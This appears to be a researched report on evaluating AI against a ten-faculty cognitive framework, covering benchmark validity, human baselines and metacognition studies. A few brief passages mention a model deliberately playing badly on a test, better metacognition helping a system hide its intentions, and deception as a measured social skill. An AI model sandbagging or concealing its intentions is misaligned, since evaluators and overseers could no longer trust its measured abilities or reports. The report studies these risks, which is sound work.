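Better coverage would not necessarily weaken the general factor. The ten models' average scores on Haznitrama and colleagues' three neuropsychological tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, so mostly the same models did well on both. But scores on the pattern puzzles with images correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models, these estimates are very uncertain. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.97 for the three-test average, and from about −0.6 to 0.7 for the image puzzles.

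Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that they haven't seen in training and checking whether the results still follow the general dimension. Knowing what counts as unusual is hard because developers don't disclose everything in their training data. Researchers may also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the top models do badly, which would make the general dimension look weaker than it is.

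### What would show that ten faculties are too many

To find out whether one general ability explains all the scores, researchers would need to give many different models several private tests of each faculty. The models should be of similar age and size, so that general progress doesn't create most of the correlations between scores. Versions of one model with different settings shouldn't count as separate models.

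If the ten faculties are distinct, scores on two tests of attention should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a test of memory. If scores on tests of different faculties correlated just as closely, after allowing for random error, there would be little reason to treat the faculties as separate abilities. The same comparison could show that only some faculties should be merged. Learning and memory are obvious candidates, since DeepMind already considers them hard to test separately.

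Zhu recommends adding a test of prediction, because a small but useful difference may not show up as a separate factor. Researchers could hide a model's metacognition results and predict them from a general score based on the other nine faculties. Suppose repeating the metacognition test usually changes a model's score by 3 points. Measuring metacognition separately would add almost nothing if the predictions were off by about 3 points, but it would add a good deal if they were off by 8.

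The result would have to hold for new models, including ones whose developers had concentrated on a single faculty. If it did, evaluators could estimate a model's faculty scores from one general score, or a few, instead of measuring all ten faculties. They would still need human results for each faculty to convert those estimates into a profile, because a model could be predictably strong at problem solving and weak at metacognition.

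## Whether a test measures the faculty it is named after

Every method of combining or predicting faculty scores assumes that a test of attention measures attention. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure.

A profile depends on construct validity more than a total does. Suppose a system scores 90 on a test labeled "attention" and 40 on a test labeled "memory", but the first test really depends on memory and the second on attention. Correcting the labels would leave the average at 65, but the profile has both abilities wrong, and a developer who relied on it would try to fix the wrong one. The average would also be misleading if both tests mostly measured reading comprehension, because it would count reading twice and largely leave out attention and memory.

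### What counts as evidence

Researchers check a test's validity by looking at whether its tasks cover all the important parts of an ability, whether its scores correlate with other tests of the same ability and not with tests of different ones, and whether its scores predict performance outside the test.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, even counting fairly weak evidence such as an argument that the design captured what users want. About 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough, because reviewers who rated the same papers agreed only moderately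 (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

As an example of a gap in coverage, the review cites some benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can handle large numbers.

Bean and colleagues also recommend testing separately for any skill that a benchmark requires but isn't supposed to measure. An attention test, for example, might ask a system to answer questions about a long passage full of distracting details. Evaluators could first give the system the same passage without the distractions. Suppose two systems both score 60 on the full test, but without the distractions the first scores 85 and the second scores 62. The first system has a problem with distraction, while the second probably has trouble reading.

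### Memory tests and web search

In the DeepMind paper's example of a validity problem, a system takes a memory test with web access, so its score measures how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues still want evaluators to test whole systems, including their tools. They cite developers' secrecy and the way people use these products, and they argue that a system's parts may not be separable. They add that the human brain also consists of connected systems with different functions.

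They accept that the intelligence evaluators attribute to a model will depend on its harness, the software around it that supplies instructions, tools and stored notes. They compare this awkward consequence to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026), a talk by two Kaggle employees, Nicholas Kang describes a benchmark that Kaggle published with one AI company. A competing company objected to the results and reran the benchmark with compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long task. Its own model scored much better. Kaggle had not used compaction for any model.

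The same question arises with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a special adapter from the provider. Because both the model and the setup changed, the two results don't show how much of the improvement was due to the model.

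The web-search example also fits poorly with the framework's rule that it concerns what a system does, not how it does it. If only results counted, a system that always gave the right date for a battle would have an excellent memory, even if it looked up every date. Evaluators could keep the rule by choosing tasks where searching doesn't help, such as giving a system invented facts on Monday and asking about them on Friday. A system that had saved the facts in a file would pass, which seems right under the framework because the system had retained the information.

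This would not work for world knowledge, which the paper also puts under memory, because most of it is online. The clearest solution there would be to publish results both with and without search, and to test people both ways too.

### Using human tests on AI

Some researchers object to giving AI human psychological tests at all. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

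Their argument is that a psychological test is more than a list of questions. Psychologists choose the questions because, in a particular population, the answers go along with the trait they want to measure. They describe the relationship with a simple equation:

score on a question = α + λ × ability + error

Here α is the score that someone with zero ability would get, and λ is how much the score rises with ability. A test has measurement invariance, meaning it works the same way in two groups, if α, λ and the spread of the errors are the same in both.

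Suppose that for people α is 20 and λ is 10, and that the average person has an ability of 4 and so scores 60. AI models may have seen many similar questions in training, so suppose that for them α is 50 and λ is still 10. A model with an ability of only 1 would also score 60, and its profile would put it at the human average. Comparisons between models would still be accurate, because each extra unit of ability adds 10 points for all of them. But a cognitive profile compares models with people, so α must match as well as λ.

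Researchers can test this by fitting the equation separately to people's and models' answers, but it is hard to decide which models to include. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, and it isn't clear what a representative sample of AI models would be.

Some evidence suggests that the labels on human tests don't carry over well to language models. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 openly available language models text versions of 13 tasks from human psychology. One was the n-back task, in which people watch a sequence and respond when an item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Some items are lures, which resemble a match without being one. Like people, the models responded wrongly to lures more often than to ordinary items, but they also responded wrongly to ordinary items far more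 often than people do.

The researchers then grouped the tasks by the cognitive ability they were supposed to share. These groups did not reliably predict models' scores better than random groups of the same size. If "memory" were a distinct ability in these models, a model's scores on some memory tasks should have predicted its score on another memory task better than its scores on randomly chosen tasks did. This is the most direct evidence against using human faculty labels for AI, but with only 13 tasks, each group had just a few, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage. It also left out the leading closed models.

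Tests of attitudes have had a similar problem. According to Sühr and colleagues, researchers found that human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality did not predict how models behaved in related tasks. This finding is a weaker objection to DeepMind's framework because the framework tests abilities. It is harder for a model to fake a correct solution to a puzzle than to give polite answers to a questionnaire and behave differently elsewhere.

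Correlations between tests can also mislead. Two attention tests might agree closely only because bigger models do better on both. To address this, Kearns built a statistical model that treats model size as an influence on abilities, separate from the abilities themselves. Kearns found that its estimates predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than an earlier method did.

### The reply that only performance matters

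Defenders of the framework can reply that it makes no claim about human-like traits, and that a system that does everything people can do with their memory has matched human memory for practical purposes, however it works inside.

Much of the objection doesn't apply if a system doesn't have to be humanlike. *CogGym* (2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 psychology experiments, mostly about common sense. The best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's answers to text experiments, while one half of the human sample accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's answers. The models therefore don't answer as people do. But a system could outperform nearly everyone on a reasoning test and make its few mistakes on different questions than people do, so a poor match with human answers isn't a reason to reject its percentile.

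The reply is less convincing for tasks outside the test. A high score labeled "attention" implies that the system will also handle distractions in other tasks. Psychologists have decades of evidence that people's scores on certain tests predict their performance on other tasks. They have much less evidence of this for AI systems, and the DeepMind paper offers none for its ten faculties.

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks from scratch, models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. But rankings are this stable only when the models learned from the same data. People and AI systems did not learn from the same data, so a system that beats most people on one test of a faculty may not beat them on the next. DeepMind asks for several varied tasks per faculty, which is a partial safeguard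 because evaluators could check whether a system's percentile relative to people stays similar across tasks.

AI systems also allow experiments that would be impossible with people. Evaluators can give the same model a question hundreds of times, changing only the order of the answers or the number of distractions. If a supposed attention score falls when they add distractions but not when they use rarer words, the test is probably measuring attention. Animal research may also help. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) mentions researchers who want AI testing to borrow from this field, where scientists must design careful tests without assuming their subjects think like humans.

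### How benchmarks compare AI with people

A test can also measure the wrong thing in people. In a study of viewing conditions, Kang and colleagues had trouble reproducing the published human score of 98.95% on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. Their participants scored at most 60.6%, even with unlimited time and only two answers to choose from. The researchers suspect that some details were too small to see on the screen. If so, the human score partly measured screen resolution, and a model that received the full image would look superhuman at visual search without being better at it.

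Readers usually can't check for problems like this. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports introducing benchmarks of questions about images. About half had no human results, and another 28% gave a human score without the number of participants. One report stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution.

They recommend using the same questions, answer options and scoring for people and models. The answer options alone changed human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. They also recommend showing people the question before the image, giving them unlimited time, and letting them zoom in if details matter. For benchmarks without a human comparison, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible.

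### The Kaggle contest

DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle to get missing tests built. Burnell and Kelly invited entries on five of the ten faculties from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. The $200,000 prize pool consisted of $10,000 each for the top two entries in all five categories and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entrants could try their tests on a range of leading models through Kaggle's platform.

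The contest was a quick way to collect ideas, but one month is very little time to validate a psychological test. The contest also had no category for the other five faculties.

Turn Bench, a set of simple games by two entrants, won one of the prizes for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, written by one of the two, describes the project. The games were meant to need little skill but have one clearly best strategy, so that a player who chose another would reveal a particular weakness.

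In the farm games, the player must collect resources, either by gathering some immediately or by spending several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need to change plans. The battle games are a simplified version of Pokémon, with three creatures on each side. Some creatures are strong against others, but the player has to discover which. In one version, the strengths reverse in the middle of the game.

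Each game has four versions, and the entrants ran 100 scenarios of each. To save money, they stopped a farm game and awarded a win as soon as the model switched to the right strategy, because models that switched almost always went on to win. The score therefore mostly measures whether a model changes its plan, and less whether it can carry out the new one.

In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then concluded that it "must finish" what it had started and kept building. The designer attributed failures like this to the sunk cost fallacy (continuing because of what you have already spent) or an inability to commit to a plan. Haiku's words support the first explanation, although a model's stated reasons don't always match what caused its choice.

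The battle-game example is harder to interpret. Qwen3-30B found the best matchup on its third turn but then went back to retest the worse ones. It settled on a strategy at around turn 13, just as the strengths reversed, and did not explore again. The designer thought this could show poor working memory combined with poor flexibility. But the model's input grew longer every turn, which suggests that it still included the earlier results. If so, the model was checking too much rather than forgetting. DeepMind classes both working memory and flexibility as executive functions, so that label might still be right even if the designer's diagnosis is wrong.

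Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial. This suggests that the rules are not confusing, but five people are too few to show how adults in general would do. Even if all five had won every game, the success rate among adults could be much lower. If only 55% of adults could win, five random adults would all win about one time in 20. A system compared with only five people can also only score at a percentile of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100.

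Turn Bench's designer acknowledges that a score depends on both a model's ability and how well the prompt brings that ability out, and that a model might even play badly on purpose. Testing many different prompts would give a better idea of what the model can do. The designer also doubts that the results carry over to real work. The designer thinks a good test should either closely match the real task or give stable results across many prompts and situations, and says Turn Bench "achieves neither". The benchmark is still useful as a record of the kinds of decisions models make in these games.

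### Why separate tests don't add up to a profile

Another entry on executive functions had almost nothing in common with Turn Bench. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* describes a test in which models schedule employees' shifts. Software calculates the best possible schedule, and the model gets a score from 0 to 100 for how close it comes. Scores averaged 81.5 on small problems and 28.6 on large ones.

The size of the problems also changed the ranking. Among the four models with the best averages, GPT-5.4 came second overall but last on large schedules, with 31.2. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth overall but second on large schedules, with 47.6. Evaluators would have to decide how large a schedule should be before they could say which of the two models was better at planning.

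A result of 70 on this test would not be comparable to a 70% success rate at Turn Bench, because the first is a distance from a perfect schedule and the second is a share of games won. Comparing each result with human results would put them on a common scale, but only if the people tested came from the same population. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) similarly argues that claims of human-level AI depend on the benchmark and the human sample. It proposes scales for each capability, with every level corresponding to a share of the human population.

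Even two perfectly representative samples would not be enough to combine both tests into one result for executive functions. Suppose a model is one standard deviation above the human average on each test. If the two tests count equally and scores follow a bell curve, its z-score for the combination is

z = (1 + 1) / √(2 + 2r)

where r is the correlation between people's scores on the two tests. If the tests are unrelated (r = 0), z is 1.41 and the model is at the 92nd percentile, because few people are good at both. If r is 0.5, it is at the 88th percentile, and if r is 1, at the 84th. Evaluators can estimate r only if at least some of the people take both tests. They would also have to test the same version of the model with the same harness each time.

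### Whether anyone has published a full profile

As of early December 2026, neither DeepMind nor anyone else appears to have published a full ten-faculty profile of a real system. DeepMind's next public benchmark, announced on 24 November in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026), instead uses 544 simple questions to test whether models are reliable. Oran Kelly also co-wrote the framework.

In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) explains that the exam's questions come in groups of four variants, and a model passes a group only if it gets all four right across repeated attempts. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.6% on the stricter measure. DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private, as its framework recommends, and runs the test without internet access.

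The benchmark covers 20 basic capabilities, but its results don't place models along a distribution of human scores. They also show how hard it is to isolate an ability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In one question, the model must give the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order. A model that gets it wrong may have failed to follow the instructions or misread the sign.

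The closest thing to a full profile may be *AwarenessBench* (2026), which compares language models with three groups of people on 13 cognitive functions. The best model outperformed all three groups on nine of them. Other studies also have some of the necessary parts:

| Study | What it tested | Comparison with people | Main difference from a DeepMind profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AwarenessBench* | 13 cognitive functions | three groups | different list of abilities |
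| Galatzer-Levy and colleagues | parts of an adult intelligence test | percentiles from adult norms | covers only some faculties |
| Hou and colleagues | 13 psychology tasks | data from the original studies | no common human sample |
| *CogGym* | 258 psychology experiments | people's answers to the same questions | measures similarity to people, not standing among them |

Evaluators could not fill in a ten-faculty profile by taking one result from each study, because the studies used different people and tests labeled "working memory" in two studies may not measure the same ability.

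## Strong problem solving with weak metacognition or social cognition

The invented system in the earlier examples was at about the 99th percentile for problem solving and the 16th for metacognition. Real models are also strong at problem solving, and now solve open problems in mathematics. It is harder to establish that they are weak at metacognition. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that researchers often consider metacognition missing from current AI systems. That could mean that models are below the human median in metacognition, or only that they are worse at it than at the things they do best.

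*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared models directly with people in two trivia games. A mild version of the uneven profile appeared in two of eight cases. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the results don't show where the leading models of late 2026 stand. Placing models on a human scale is even harder for social cognition.

### The parts of the two faculties

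Burnell and colleagues divide each faculty into three parts:

| Faculty | Part | Abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metacognition | Knowledge | knowing one's own limits, habits, ways of learning and stored knowledge |
| Metacognition | Monitoring | estimating one's chance of being right, noticing errors, judging how well learning is going, judging where a piece of information came from |
| Metacognition | Control | correcting errors, choosing a suitable way to learn |
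| Social cognition | Social perception | reading facial expressions, tone of voice and body language |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind | working out other people's beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions |
| Social cognition | Social skills | following social norms, cooperating, negotiating, deceiving, persuading |

Many tests of metacognition in language models measure only one of these abilities, estimating how likely an answer is to be right. A model that does badly on such a test might still be good at correcting its errors once someone points them out. Researchers also disagree about what "metacognition" means. According to Liu and colleagues, some use it for any model that reviews and revises its answer, a much looser meaning than the one in psychology.

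### Calibration and discrimination

A system's estimates of its chance of being right can be good in one sense and bad in another. Calibration means its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, which psychologists also call sensitivity, means it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

The simplest measure of calibration is the gap between the two averages:

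calibration error = |average confidence − accuracy|

The bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so being 10 points too confident counts the same as being 10 points too cautious. A stricter version sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group and weights it by the group's share of the answers:

calibration error = (n₁/N) × |confidence₁ − accuracy₁| + (n₂/N) × |confidence₂ − accuracy₂| + …

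Here N is the total number of answers and n₁ is the number in group 1.

Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer 80% confidence. Model B gives 100% to its 80 right answers and 50% to its 20 wrong ones. Model C gives 100% to 50 of its answers and 60% to the other 50, but gets 40 right in each group.

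| | Average confidence | Simple calibration error | Grouped calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80% | 0 points | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Model B | 90% | 10 points | 10 points | 1 |
| Model C | 80% | 0 points | 20 points | 0.5 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but users can't find its 20 mistakes from its confidence ratings. Model B is overconfident, yet a user who checked only the answers it gave 50% confidence would find every mistake. Model C looks perfect on the simple measure because its overconfidence in one half cancels out its underconfidence in the other.

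The difference matters when a model can choose not to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 5, Model A would lose an average of 0.2 points per question it answered (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5), so it should abstain every time and score 0. Model B can score 80 by answering only when it is 100% confident. A profile that measured metacognition by calibration alone would rank Model A above Model B.

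Results also depend on how researchers measure a model's confidence. They can ask the model for a number, ask it to express its certainty in words, or look at the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these methods do not measure the same thing, and that models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence.

### Separating metacognition from accuracy

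When AUROC is used to measure metacognition, a model can score higher on a task it finds easy without being any better at judging itself, because it has clearer evidence to base its confidence on. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend a correction for this from psychology.

It starts with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart:

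d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. In one of their tasks, a model has to detect whether someone has removed a "the" from a sentence. If it flags 84% of the altered sentences and 16% of the intact ones, its d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

The researchers then use only the model's confidence ratings to calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce those ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the real d′. If meta-d′ is 1.5 and d′ is 2, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means that the confidence ratings reflect only part of the information the model had for the task. An M-ratio of 1 is normally the best possible.

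Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and a Mistral model from August 2025 on this task and two others: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and whether it came from speech or writing. They used at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. DeepSeek's AUROC on the positive-or-negative task was higher than Mistral's on the speech-or-writing task, but its M-ratio was lower, so the correction reversed that comparison.

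An M-ratio of 0.65 is well below the ideal, but people fall short of the ideal too. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether 0.65 is above or below the human median.

### Comparisons with people

Cash and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with human participants in five studies, whose tasks included predicting American football results, playing the drawing game Pictionary and answering trivia questions. For discrimination, they analyzed 14 comparisons in two ways each. The models did better than people in 10 of the 28 results, equally well in 14 and worse in four. In calibration error, the models did better in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally well in four and worse in seven.

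Unlike those counts, the two trivia games can show whether the models were worse at metacognition than at the tasks themselves, because Cash and colleagues published averages and standard deviations for the 110 people who played each game. The table converts each model's average over 100 games into a z-score, so a positive number means the model did better than the average person. The last column compares a player's number of correct answers with the player's own estimate after the game.

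| Game | Model | Right answers | Telling right from wrong (AUROC) | Estimating its total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| General trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.8 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| General trivia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| General trivia | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| University trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| University trivia | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
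| University trivia | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| University trivia | Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes closest to this uneven profile. The university game asked about an unnamed American university, using data that players could not look up. Sonnet got 19.3 of 30 questions right, compared with 15.5 for people, but its confidence was a worse guide than theirs to which answers were right. It estimated its total score better than people did, so only part of its monitoring was weak. ChatGPT-4o shows a weaker version of this pattern in the same game.

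In six of the eight cases, the model had a higher z-score for answering correctly than for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its metacognition was therefore often weaker than its accuracy, but usually not below the human average. Trivia tests knowledge and estimation more than problem solving, so the table is only a partial test of this profile.

The AUROC column calls for particular caution because each game has only 22 or 30 questions. If a player's confidence ratings were pure guesswork, their AUROC would still vary by roughly 0.1 from game to game. The standard deviation among people was 0.08 to 0.10, so chance could explain most of the differences between them. Researchers can use the games to compare the average person with a model's average run, but not to assign a reliable percentile.

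People had a clearer advantage in learning from experience. Their estimates of their own scores became more accurate after they had played, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini tended to become less accurate, although Claude 3.5 Haiku's improved in both trivia games. In Pictionary, Gemini correctly guessed fewer than one of 20 sketches on average. It had predicted about 10 before the game, and afterwards it estimated 14.

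*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and 69 people. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of the models on a 24-question confidence test (88 out of 100) and the worst on a 12-question one (41). On the shorter test, it rated its confidence at 100 for 11 answers and 95 for the other, but the software marked four answers wrong.

Part of this gap, which looks like a serious failure of self-monitoring, comes from the scoring. Oliveira deducts up to 30 points from models whose confidence hardly varies, and without this penalty Flash would have scored 60. At least one correct answer was also marked wrong, because Flash included a middle initial that was not in the answer key when it named the winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics.

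On the longer test, the correlation between confidence and correctness was about 0.2 for people and ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for the models. This is weak evidence that some models exceed the human average, because Oliveira calculated the human and model correlations differently. The people were also far from the representative sample DeepMind proposes, since 97% had at least a bachelor's degree and 88% used AI daily. Two of the five tasks in the full set involve finding errors in someone else's claims or reasoning, which seems closer to reasoning than to metacognition.

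### Tests of newer models

For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They included leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every question and rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

AUROCs ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. General ability did not guarantee good discrimination. GPT-5.4 reached only 0.65, while GPT-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, reached 0.79.

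A newer model can get a higher AUROC without becoming better at monitoring itself. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. The older model got 321 questions wrong with a confidence of at least 70, and the newer model got 83% of these right. On the ones it still got wrong, its confidence was less than 3 points lower than the older model's, so it had mostly stopped making the mistakes rather than become less confident when it made them.

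Claude Opus's AUROC rose from 0.71 in version 4.1 to 0.80 in version 4.5, but the model improved in a different way. Version 4.5 corrected only 35% of version 4.1's confident mistakes, but average confidence in the remaining ones fell from 89 to 81. A profile that used AUROC alone would show better metacognition in both families.

Cacioli did not test people, and human results from other tasks are a poor substitute. In the studies by Cash and colleagues, the average person's AUROC was 0.55 on general trivia and 0.83 on Pictionary. An AUROC of 0.81 on MMLU could therefore be well above the human median or slightly below it.

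Monitoring is also harder to measure in better models. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92 on 108 medical questions. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 but report no AUROC for it, and they call for harder questions because of a ceiling effect. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it is hard to estimate for a model that makes almost no mistakes.

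A more basic doubt is whether models know anything about themselves in particular. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer a range of questions. On questions where one model predicted success and another did not, the more confident model did hardly any better. The correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in success was 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.07 for a set of mathematics problems, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

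Moran and Whiting also asked some models to estimate their confidence on the same questions 20 times. In six of seven tests, the average confidence of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated estimates did. They conclude that models recognize which questions are hard for language models in general but know little about their own strengths. Under DeepMind's taxonomy, recognizing which questions are generally hard would be closer to world knowledge than to metacognition.

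People may also judge difficulty mainly by what anyone would find hard. Moran and Whiting did not test people, so their finding does not show that the models are below the human median.

When asked whether they could solve one of the mathematics problems, reasoning models often solved it. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge. It arguably would count under DeepMind's framework, which concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. Still, solving the problem to find out wouldn't help a user who wants to know in advance whether a long and expensive attempt is worthwhile.

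### Choosing when to answer

A model's stated confidence may not match its behavior. Twenty of the models in Cacioli's study also took a test in which they could keep or withdraw each answer. Their AUROCs on that test had a correlation of 0.00 with their AUROCs on MMLU. Some Gemma models passed checks on their keep-or-withdraw choices, but their stated confidence was little better than chance. A model's metacognition score could therefore depend heavily on which format evaluators use.

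Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted methods that psychologists use with animals instead of relying on models' stated confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a difficult question itself or passes it to a simulated teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers, so a model that knows which questions it will get wrong should pass those on.

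Ackerman tested whether 17 models chose to answer the science and general-knowledge questions they had got right in an earlier test. After allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length, the correlation between choosing to answer and past correctness was at most 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when he replaced past correctness with the model's earlier token probabilities, which measure its uncertainty between the possible answers. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than either member would have alone, by 5 and 9 percentage points on two sets of questions.

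Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record. OpenAI's models, especially GPT-5, were the most inclined to answer rather than delegate. A model might detect its own uncertainty and still answer because its training rewarded answering. DeepMind would call that a propensity rather than a lack of ability, but it would lower the score just as a lack of ability would.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model sees a question again and is told that its previous answer, which it can't see, was wrong. If it can work out what it would have said, it can choose something else. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, he could rule out simpler explanations, such as choosing at random, on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

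Ackerman presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and listed human baselines for the Second Chance Game as future work. The newest models he tested came out in August 2025. He found weak abilities that were generally stronger in newer models, but his results don't show how those abilities compare with people's.

Servajean and Servajean had more encouraging results when they told models that one of two answers carried a high risk. In most cases, the models became more reluctant to give the risky answer, and GPT-5 did so in every task. Their ability to tell the two kinds of sentence apart showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons between risk conditions, so they were not simply avoiding the risky answer at random. This adjustment is a form of metacognitive control, though the instructions told the models exactly which answer to be careful with.

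### Theory of mind in text and in conversation

Researchers often test theory of mind with short written stories. In a typical one, Anna puts her keys in a drawer, Ben moves them while she is out, and the test-taker has to say where Anna will look first. A test-taker who tracks Anna's beliefs will choose the drawer, even though the keys are no longer there.

Cash and colleagues cite a study by Strachan and others in which GPT-4 largely outperformed people on a set of theory-of-mind tasks, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had mixed results. They also cite counterexamples from Rodriguez and Oppenheimer, and a study by Elyoseph and others in which GPT showed more emotional awareness than people typically do.

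On Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, by contrast, GPT-4 got neither of the two points for theory of mind, while GPT-5 got both. A model can therefore beat people on one set of theory-of-mind tasks and fail another. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, but these results give little reason to assume that models are weaker than people at theory of mind in text.

Conversation is harder than a story test because the model has to detect misunderstandings without being told whose belief to consider. The other person's beliefs and mood can change with every reply. Social perception also depends on faces and voices, which a written test leaves out.

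The Delegate Game tests a small part of this. Nearly all the models in Ackerman's study took a teammate's ability into account, passing it more questions when its record was better. But the teammate was simulated, and the models had its results in writing.

Ackerman also cites work by Jones and Bergen in which models passed the Turing test, where people chat by text and try to tell whether their partner is human. Seeming human to a stranger in live conversation takes some social skill, but fluent small talk might be enough, so passing the test doesn't show that a model understands what the stranger believes or wants.

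Evaluators could measure a model's standing in live interaction by having it and a large sample of people negotiate with the same kinds of partner. They would have to assign the partners at random, since even a poor negotiator can do well against someone who gives in easily. They would also need separate tests of social perception, with sound and video. The story tasks, the Delegate Game and the Turing test do not together provide a score for social cognition as a whole, so a current model's standing on that faculty remains unknown.

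### Persuasion and deception as social skills

Even a reliable score for social cognition would be hard to interpret, because it combines cooperation and negotiation with deception and persuasion. If two systems had the same score, the one better at cooperating would probably be better to work with, while the one better at deceiving could do more harm.

Safety training could also lower the score. If a developer trains a model to refuse to deceive people, the model will do badly on a deception test whether or not it has the ability. Evaluators might then record this refusal as a social weakness. They could avoid this by reporting deception and persuasion separately and noting when a model refused a task.

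Persuasion is a particular concern in a model with poor metacognition. Cash and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and others in which users were more confident in models' answers than the models' own token probabilities justified. In a study by Colombatto and Fleming, people attributed more confidence to AI systems than to other people who gave the same answers. A persuasive model that can't detect its own errors could therefore mislead many people even if it had no skill at deception. Better metacognition would reduce that risk, but Ackerman warns that it could also help a system hide its intentions.

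## Comparing two models by their profiles

One cognitive profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every faculty and higher on at least one. A model at the 80th percentile on all ten faculties dominates a model at the 60th on all ten. But if the second model is at the 85th percentile on memory, neither dominates, even though the first is still higher on the other nine.

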